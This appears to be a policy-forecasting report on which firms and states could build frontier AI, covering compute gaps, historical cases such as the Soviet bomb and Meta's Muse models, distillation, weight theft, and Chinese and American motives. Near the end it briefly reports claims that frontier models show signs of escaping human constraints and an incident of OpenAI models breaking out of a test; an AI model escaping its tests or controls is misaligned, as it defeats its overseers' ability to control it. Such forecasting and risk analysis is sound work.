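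All of these estimates compare only released models, so they understate the lag behind the best existing model. Zhang notes that Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns.

The gap in compute between the United States and China is much wider than the gap in model ability. If the world's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a country with one-seventh of the American amount is roughly where the United States was twenty months ago. Yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind. The comparison is rough because it compares a national total with individual models, but it suggests that borrowed methods, distillation and more efficient designs make up for more than half of the compute shortage.

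Another reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole AI industry. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers, so its developers earn less money for the next model. Chinese benchmark scores don't show this shortage, and an analyst who looks only at chip counts will underestimate Chinese models.

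### What holds each actor back

The table below combines this evidence into a judgment about five types of actor. "Binds" marks the resource that most limits each actor's ability to build a frontier model.

Other states are the most varied group. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, so compute is the first thing most other governments lack. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states using energy and capital to attract developers. A country that succeeds at this then mainly lacks people and know-how, because owning the data center where an American company trains its models does not teach anyone else how to train one.

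Small private groups can't build a frontier model, but they can run and modify an open-weight model that is a few months older, and compute hardly limits them in doing so. A forecast about such a group should depend mainly on which models it can download and whether it has the skill to adapt one to cause the harm it intends.

| Actor | Compute | Talent | Tacit knowledge | User base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
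| Leading US firms | Binds: they have the most, but the supply of chips limits further growth | Ample | Strongest, especially for large runs | Large revenue and wide reach |
| Chinese firms | Binds: about a tenth of the world's compute is in China | Strong, though some researchers leave | Months behind, and quick to copy | Wide reach, little revenue |
| Other states | Binds most of them | Thin, and American firms pay more | Binds those that can buy chips | Small |
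| Academic groups | Binds | Strong | Good on methods, weak on large runs | None, and little need of one |
| Small private groups | Binds for training, but not for altering open-weight models | Few people | Binds for altering open-weight models | None |

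## How quickly have firms and states gained the motive or capability they lacked?

A forecaster can judge an actor's motive and capability correctly today and still be wrong a few years later, because either can change. Google went from holding back its chatbot to opening one to the public in under four months. The Soviet Union successfully tested an atomic bomb four years after Stalin ordered one. Japan's government spent a decade trying to build computers that could reason, without success.

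### The Soviet atomic bomb

Stalin gave the bomb top priority in August 1945, two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima. He had able physicists and could give them as much labour and money as he liked, though the war had wrecked much of the country's industry. American analysts thought he lacked uranium. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%.

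In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated that estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

The analysts' confidence came from prewar geological surveys, and they kept to the surveys when better evidence arrived. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that Soviet factories could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because they believed the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to make that much metal. In fact, the Soviet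 Union had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946.

American experience was a better guide to the date of the first Soviet atomic test than the analysts' final forecast, though Steury argues that it was a poor one. In June 1947 the analysts worked out a worst case, in which the Soviet Union had just started a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would move at the American pace. That gave January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946. Counting from that date at the American pace gives August 1949, the month of the test.

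The Soviet project kept up with the American one despite poor ore and war damage, partly because it had help. Spies inside the American project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Captured and recruited German scientists helped make uranium metal. Soviet physicists could also read the official American account of the project, published in 1945, and they knew that a bomb would work. Steury notes that as late as 1950 the CIA did not believe spying on the American project had helped the Soviets.

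The analysts also had evidence of Stalin's motive. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an American paper from 1948, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed" by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. A ruler as powerful as Stalin would probably respond by giving the project more people and equipment. After the test, analysts overcorrected. According to Yusuf, an American government paper of 1950 predicted as many as 200 Soviet nuclear weapons by mid-1954, which was far too high.

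### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The computer would use many processors at once and logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. The ministry spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), and the project employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

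Many foreign observers expected Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to succeed. Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, and in 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that Japan might take the lead in computing. The US defence department started its own large AI programme the same year.

The engineers did build the hardware, producing five models of a parallel computer, one with 512 processors, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's computer museum. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special machines offered little advantage, and nobody had found a way to get useful intelligence out of logic programming. When the project ended, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals", in a New York Times story posted online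 by San José State University.

Some observers judge the project more kindly. The British computer scientist Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, praised its planners for gathering the best ideas from around the world and building a consensus on them. The magazine Tokyo Weekender credits the project with 382 patents, but blames its staffing. Firms lent graduates to the project about six months after hiring them, which the magazine thinks held the young engineers back.

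Better staffing would probably not have been enough. In 1945 Soviet physicists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one, but in 1982 nobody knew how to make a computer reason as the ministry wanted. The consensus plan made this worse by committing everyone to one approach for ten years. A forecaster who saw a rich government with a clear purpose needed to ask whether anyone had already done what it was trying to do.

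### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, and published it in 2017. Google also had its own AI chips and billions of search users. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations, but did not let the public use it freely. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

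A forecaster in 2021 who ranked companies by capability would have expected Google to release the first popular chatbot. But Google had reasons to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could damage its reputation for accurate answers, and one that worked well could take traffic from the search pages that carried its advertising. OpenAI had much less to lose on either count, and it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

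ChatGPT's popularity reversed Google's incentives by making waiting seem riskier than releasing a flawed product. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google's earlier worry about flawed products had been reasonable, since Bard's first advertisement contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

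Google's capability was also less complete than it looked. Bard was weaker than ChatGPT at first because Google had less practice at tuning a chatbot for the public, and Google took much longer to build the strongest model than to release a chatbot. By late October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed it within three weeks.

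### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023. The same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so a forecaster who relied on his public position would have misjudged his motive. The company had no model, no large computing cluster and almost no staff. But Musk was very rich, could raise more money, and had helped found OpenAI in 2015. He soon hired about ten researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

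xAI showed its first model, Grok, in November 2023. By the company's own figures, it was slightly better than the model behind the original ChatGPT and clearly worse than GPT-4. To catch up, xAI bought compute faster than most people in the industry thought possible. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days, then doubled it in another 92. Grok 4 topped Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July 2025, 28 months after Musk registered the company.

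xAI did not keep the lead. A year later Grok 4.5 scored 54, six points behind the best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). It was the company's first model trained with Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported. In August 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays an account from five anonymous insiders that Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Money and determination took xAI to the top once, but its rivals had plenty of both too.

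### Meta

In early 2025 Meta had compute, money and over three billion daily users, but its Llama 4 models disappointed. That June, as part of a hiring drive, it invested $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new division, Superintelligence Labs (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Forecasters would have ranked Meta near the top if they looked at its chips, but dismissed it if they looked at Llama 4.

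The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it a score of 52 on the index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was still weak at coding and at carrying out long tasks on its own, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. By September a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 and ranked third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

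Meta's position looked much worse after Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's benchmarks on 27 October. Now 60% of the score depends on questions or answers that are not public. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37, and the median for comparable models is 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Scores on the old and new scales are not directly comparable, but Meta also lost ground relative to others. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so some of Meta's apparent progress probably came from familiarity with the old questions.

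Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. In an interview, Wang called the Wonder models "competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Muse Wonder scores 44 on the revised index (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores about 62, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher still (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Muse Wonder's score may understate Meta's capability, because a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the index's nine tests in October. In late 2026, Meta therefore trails the leaders but is a strong competitor. It reached this position within a year and a half of a failed model, while planning to spend up to $145 billion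 on AI in 2026.

### DeepSeek

Few forecasters in 2022 would have named High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, as a future AI leader. The fund used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips before American export restrictions began in October 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 to work on general-purpose AI.

DeepSeek then lacked a steady supply of top chips. For a year afterwards, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to make better use of the slow connections. They also designed their V3 model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or piece of a word, which greatly reduces the computation. V3 came out in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025. That month, OpenAI said it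 had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so better engineering may not be the whole explanation.

Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from getting close to the frontier, but it has since fallen back. In October 2026 its best open-weight model scored 32 on the revised index, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 36 for Anthropic's small, cheap model. Moonshot AI scored 46 with a model it had not yet released for download. Forecasters would have been wrong to assume in 2022 that the controls would keep every Chinese company far behind, or in early 2025 that DeepSeek would stay level with the leaders.

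### Motive that built capability, and capability that waited

The table shows how long each change took. The endpoints are not equally hard to reach, because a public chatbot is a much smaller achievement than a nuclear test.

| Actor | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Bard opens to the public, March 2023 | 4 months |
| Meta | Scale AI deal, June 2025 | New division's first model ranks fourth, April 2026 | 10 months |
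| DeepSeek | Company founded, mid-2023 | R1 released, January 2025 | About 18 months |
| xAI | Company registered, March 2023 | Grok 4 ranks first, July 2025 | 28 months |
| Soviet Union | Stalin's order, August 1945 | First test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fifth Generation | Project begins, 1982 | Project ends without its main goal, 1992 | Never |

Google had most of the capability to release a chatbot but lacked a motive, so once it had one it could move in months. Stalin and Musk wanted something they could not yet build, so they acquired the means. Meta had wanted a leading model for years and already had the chips, so its delay was the time it took to assemble a new team and train a model. DeepSeek was a mixed case, because High-Flyer already had the chips before Liang decided to use them for general-purpose AI. The ministry behind the Fifth Generation project had a strong motive, and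 the project built impressive machines, but they did not do what the ministry wanted.

Forecasters should consider how long an actor would need to build a dangerous system, because two actors with the same motive today and the same chance of success if they try can still differ in how likely they are to build it within the forecast period. Suppose neither actor wants to build the system, but each has a 10% chance every year of changing its mind. One would then need four months and the other four years, and both would certainly succeed. Over a five-year forecast, the fast actor has a 39% chance of having built the system, because it can change its mind as late as four months before the end and still finish. The slow actor has a 10% chance, because it must change its mind in the first year.

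### The routes to capability

#### Hiring

An actor that hires experienced people gains their tacit knowledge at once instead of through years of trial and error. Meta's new division produced a competitive model in nine months this way. But people who have changed employer once may do so again. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers Meta recruited, is leaving after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Luke Metz, whom Meta hired in August 2026, had already left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and then returned to OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Hiring is also mostly limited to actors that can pay well and recruit openly, and Aum Shinrikyo had the money but could not recruit openly.

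#### Buying compute

xAI showed that a determined buyer can build a huge cluster in about four months, provided that the chips and electricity are available. Actors subject to export controls may not be able to do this at any price. Nor are chips enough: xAI and Meta both had more of them than most of their rivals, and both spent much of 2026 behind the leaders.

#### Copying published work

Published work is free to copy, so a leader can lose its advantage quickly. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after Google published the transformer. A follower still needs the skill to make the method work, and leading companies now publish less. An actor that only copies also stays behind whoever it copies.

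#### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model thousands or millions of questions, records its answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest. This can be very cheap. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples, then spent less than $100 training a small Meta model on them. The resulting model seemed to follow instructions about as well as OpenAI's.

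Part of that result was an illusion. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that imitation models learned a stronger model's confident style but gained little in factual accuracy, except on tasks like those in their training examples. Distillation became more useful once stronger models wrote out their reasoning. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google system. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model did better than an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some competition mathematics. They started from a strong model that Alibaba had trained at great expense, so the worked answers probably drew out abilities it mostly had already. An actor still needs a good model to start from, but it can now download one.

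The developer of the stronger model can also interfere with distillation by closing accounts or hiding its model's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic supports tighter export controls, so it had an interest in making the accusation public, but the figures suggest that distillation at scale is hard to hide.

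Distillation may also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12. The gap was widest on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning and on one of long scientific tasks. Followers could show this pattern if they had learned to handle familiar questions without gaining all the ability behind them, but a shortage of compute could also produce it.

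#### Theft

An actor that steals a design doesn't have to discover what works, but it must still build the technology. The Soviet Union had the plans for a working bomb in 1945 and needed four more years to produce the plutonium. The centrifuge plans that A.Q. Khan stole probably slowed Pakistan down. Theft of AI designs has similar limits, because an actor with the plans for a supercomputer still needs the chips. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

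A thief who steals a model's weights, or parameters, gets the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The leading companies guard their best models much more carefully, but a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain them.

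Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to acquire a given level of model ability, but it teaches the thief little about how to train the next model. The stolen copy falls further behind the newest models each month, and the thief needs enough chips to run it. Neither limit matters much to a criminal gang or military unit that wants to do harm with today's best model. An actor racing to build the most powerful system would gain only a temporary boost. Weight theft therefore matters more when forecasting weaponised AI than when forecasting uncontrollable frontier systems.

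### The cases nobody remembers

Most of these six cases are well known because the actor succeeded or nearly did. That makes them useful evidence about how actors change and how long it takes, but poor evidence about how often they succeed. Suppose that 20 companies set out to build a leading model and four succeed. If people later remember all four successes and only one of the failures, the success rate will seem to be 80% when it was 20%.

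Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI with two others in 2022. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. A forecaster that summer would reasonably have rated its chances above those of xAI, which had not yet shown a model. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and Inflection stopped trying to compete at the frontier. Germany's Aleph Alpha, which also had substantial backing, turned in 2024 from building its own large models towards helping businesses use AI.

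The conclusion drawn from a case also depends on when it is judged. DeepSeek looked like a triumph in January 2025 and xAI did in July 2025, but both were well behind in late 2026. Meta went from failure to third place and down again within 18 months. A writer who picks the date with hindsight can make almost any of these cases support almost any lesson.

Actors that had the capability but never found a motive are even harder to see. Google's case became famous because the company changed its mind, but reporters had nothing to write about when a company could have built a chatbot and decided not to. A forecaster who relies on cases like Google's will therefore probably overestimate how often a latent capability turns into a product.

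Hymans could count failed nuclear projects because historians have a nearly complete list of states that tried to build a bomb. Nobody has an equally good list for frontier AI. A forecaster could pick a date, list every company that had raised, say, $1 billion by then to train its own models, and later count how many reached the frontier. The forecaster has to make the list before the outcomes are known, because a list made afterwards will leave out companies like Inflection.

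## How can outsiders tell what AI developers and governments want?

Outsiders have to infer an actor's motives from what it says, buys and gives up. American analysts did this well for Sweden in the 1960s and badly for Iraq in 2002. It is harder with AI, because almost everyone involved has a commercial or diplomatic reason to describe their aims in a particular way.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How easily an actor can fake it | How outsiders misread it |
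|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Very easily | They take sales talk for a plan, or a plan for sales talk |
| Spending | With difficulty, if the sums are large | The same chips can train new models or serve customers |
| Hiring | With some difficulty, since good staff are expensive | A specialist's job may reveal the topic but not the purpose |
| Internal documents | With difficulty, unless somebody forges a leak | The writer may be trying to impress a boss or an investor |
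| Costly acts | With great difficulty | A shortage can look like restraint |
| Past conduct | It cannot be faked afterwards | The motive may have lapsed, as in Iraq |

Outsiders can go wrong by believing public statements or by dismissing them. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him. But in 1961 the Soviet Union had only about four launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party's 1998 manifesto promised nuclear weapons. American officials discounted it as campaign talk, and India tested five devices within two months of the party taking office.

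Political scientists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. A costly signal uses up resources the actor can't recover or limits its later choices. Any actor can issue a friendly press release, whatever its motives, but only a sincere one is likely to make a large sacrifice.

An analyst can estimate how strongly evidence points to a motive by asking how much more likely that evidence would be if the actor had the motive than if it did not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company is trying to build AI that improves itself. Perhaps 90% of companies with that aim would announce it, but so would 60% of those without it, because the claim attracts investors. An announcement then raises the estimate only to 39%. If the company instead devotes half its chips to automating its own research, which 60% of companies with the aim and 5% of those without it would do, the estimate rises from 30%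 to 84%. These figures are invented, but they show why one expensive act can be stronger evidence of motive than a dozen interviews.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments have judged their adversaries' intentions. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents from three cases: Britain assessing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration assessing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration assessing Mikhail Gorbachev.

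Political leaders relied on prior beliefs, vivid events and their impressions of the other side's leaders. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military strength. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that its aims were expansionist, partly because he felt betrayed by Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met that summer. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the motive was mainly defensive. The two men disagreed even though an invasion involves as much risk and sacrifice as any signal a state can send.

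Intelligence agencies judged other states' intentions mostly by counting weapons. In the 1970s, the CIA saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic and the American military agencies saw it as driven to expand, but they all argued from Soviet military power. The agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also thought it was more aggressive. Britain's chiefs of staff judged the danger of war largely by Germany's readiness to fight one. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939.

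Yarhi-Milo also found that some of the American reasoning was circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then treated those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

The study was not designed to measure whether leaders or agencies were more often right, and all three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships. The British chiefs of staff also left most political intelligence to the Foreign Office, so their silence on politics is weaker evidence. The nuclear analysts Miller describes reasoned well about what West Germany and Japan wanted, but those countries were allies with open politics and well-staffed American embassies. Analysts probably rely most on weapons counts when they have little other information.

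Inferring intent from capabilities or from personal relationships is risky with AI. An analyst who counts chips may conclude that a country with few of them isn't trying to build the strongest systems. A president who gets on well with a rival may trust an assurance that contains no actual commitment.

### Does the Chinese state want superintelligence?

The main current dispute about motive is whether China is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly everything. The debate also often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, stronger AI. Some people expect recursive self-improvement to lead quickly to superintelligence.

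Much American policy depends on the answer. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument that America should slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. The last step is a claim about motive, and many of the people who made it to Thompson began by saying they weren't China experts.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian suggests asking what a speaker means by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", for example, but its name isn't evidence of a national AGI project.

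Most of the evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the existing economy. Its main AI policy, "AI+", aims to combine AI with manufacturing, science and other sectors. Xi Jinping is counting on this to make China a "modernised socialist state" by 2035, according to Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel*. In Thompson's article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders have not settled on AGI as the outcome.

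The Chinese government has become more interested in AGI. Its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways" towards AGI, and lists it separately from general-purpose large models. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that in 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could still be read as "general-purpose AI". A professor who works on AGI briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI without being convinced by it.

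A five-year plan that says a government will "explore" a technology is weak evidence of what it wants, because such plans can include many things. How quickly the government's view could change matters more. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thinks Beijing sees AI as a normal technology to make cheaply and export, but could change its mind fast if it encountered something frightening.

### What the Chinese companies want

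The case that leading Chinese companies are aiming at AGI is much stronger. The best evidence is leaked minutes from a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told them the company puts nearly all its resources into finding the limits of machine intelligence and had once considered closing its consumer products. He expected AI research to become "self-iteration" and AI systems to then solve robotics.

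The minutes could be fake, and Bloomberg had not verified them (Fan and Li 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). But state-owned Yicai reported on a transcript of the meeting, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and Bloomberg had separately heard that DeepSeek's managers were telling investors the same thing. DeepSeek also suspended a funding round of at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports. A forgery might have angered him too, but it is hard to see why a forger would invent a founder who tells investors that profit can wait. People raising money don't normally say that, which also makes the content credible.

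Each statement from another company is weaker evidence, but there are many of them. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, 2026). In September, thirty-five Chinese researchers published a five-level roadmap towards AI that builds its successors (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

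Some developers work on recursive self-improvement without using the term. Qian points out that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai fed records of its AI agents' work back into training, and its system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched for the phrase would have missed both.

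Z.ai's chief executive described the company's vision of self-improving AI shortly before it sold shares to the public, when a grand ambition was good marketing, so the statement may not show what the company intends. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026), found that Chinese developers were all automating the machinery that builds AI, but that none dared let AI alter a model's weights directly. That could be caution, or the technique may not work well enough yet, and outsiders would have a hard time telling which because the developers' behavior would look the same either way.

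A shortage of chips also makes the evidence for diffusion harder to interpret. Qian argues that Chinese researchers emphasise robots and learning from the physical world partly because China has factories and lacks compute. If so, their theory of AGI may change when their supply of chips changes.

The Chinese state and Chinese AI companies can want different things. Chinese laboratory leaders told visitors from the Asia Society that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing open models, even as Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on the best ones (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A state investment fund owns part of DeepSeek, and the government could surely stop any company, but companies could try to build AGI without the government wanting it. If four companies each had an independent 50% chance of making a serious attempt, and the government let them, the chance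 that at least one did would be 94%. The claim that China is trying to build AGI is probably true of several companies but only partly true of the state.

### Wanting strong AI and wanting uncontrolled AI

None of this shows that anyone in China wants AI beyond human control. An actor can want very powerful AI and also fear losing control of it, and most of those who have spoken about it seem to do both.

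The most striking evidence on the state's view is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet.

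An essay is weak evidence of intent, but one in *Qiushi* is stronger evidence than an executive's interview, because the Party controls what its theory journal prints. The Party's interests still affect how to read the warning. The essay criticises unilateral export controls and presents China as a leader in global governance, and warning of a shared danger supports both points. In July a commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test as evidence that the American approach was careless. The November warning is more surprising because it blames no country. However, the essay does not call for a slowdown, and it favours giving industry room to experiment.

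The companies seem less worried. Over four hours, the dangers of AGI never came up in the DeepSeek minutes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American work on keeping AI under control. Tang did warn about human oversight. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks Americans talk about, and said that developers "may need to speed up their pace", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

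The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want strong AI and will accept some risk to get it, and a company needs no other motive to build an uncontrollable system.

### The Trump–Xi talks

Some public statements reveal little about what a government wants, as the 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping show. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage AI and not rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi in Washington, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and should not combine its efforts with China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). But the two governments agreed the same day to set up a formal dialogue on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*,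 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little.

Trump may have changed his mind between September and November, or he may have said what suited each audience. Nothing in the public accounts requires either side to give anything up yet. Agreeing to let inspectors count chips or watch large training runs would be much better evidence of what a government wants, because a government that meant to cheat would be reluctant to sign.

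### What the American developers want

The American companies are more open about wanting self-improving AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research helps build the next generation of models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is aiming for AI that can build its own successor without human help by 2028. These statements, along with their companies' heavy spending on compute, give outsiders better evidence of this motive than they have for almost any other actor.

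AI developers' reasons for building the technology are hard to establish. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to help the world get through the arrival of powerful AI safely. Both are compatible with almost any behaviour, including building powerful AI as fast as possible. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

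Internal documents support the view that fear of rivals was part of the motive from the beginning. In a May 2015 email released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. All three companies were started partly because their founders distrusted someone else with the technology.

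Commercial pressure on the companies increased as they grew. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in October 2025 completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic warned investors of existential dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that the company fears these dangers, but it does show that people there had considered them.

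Voluntary safety commitments are useful evidence mainly when they become hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. These cases show that each company valued staying competitive more than keeping its promise, though they don't prove that the promises were insincere.

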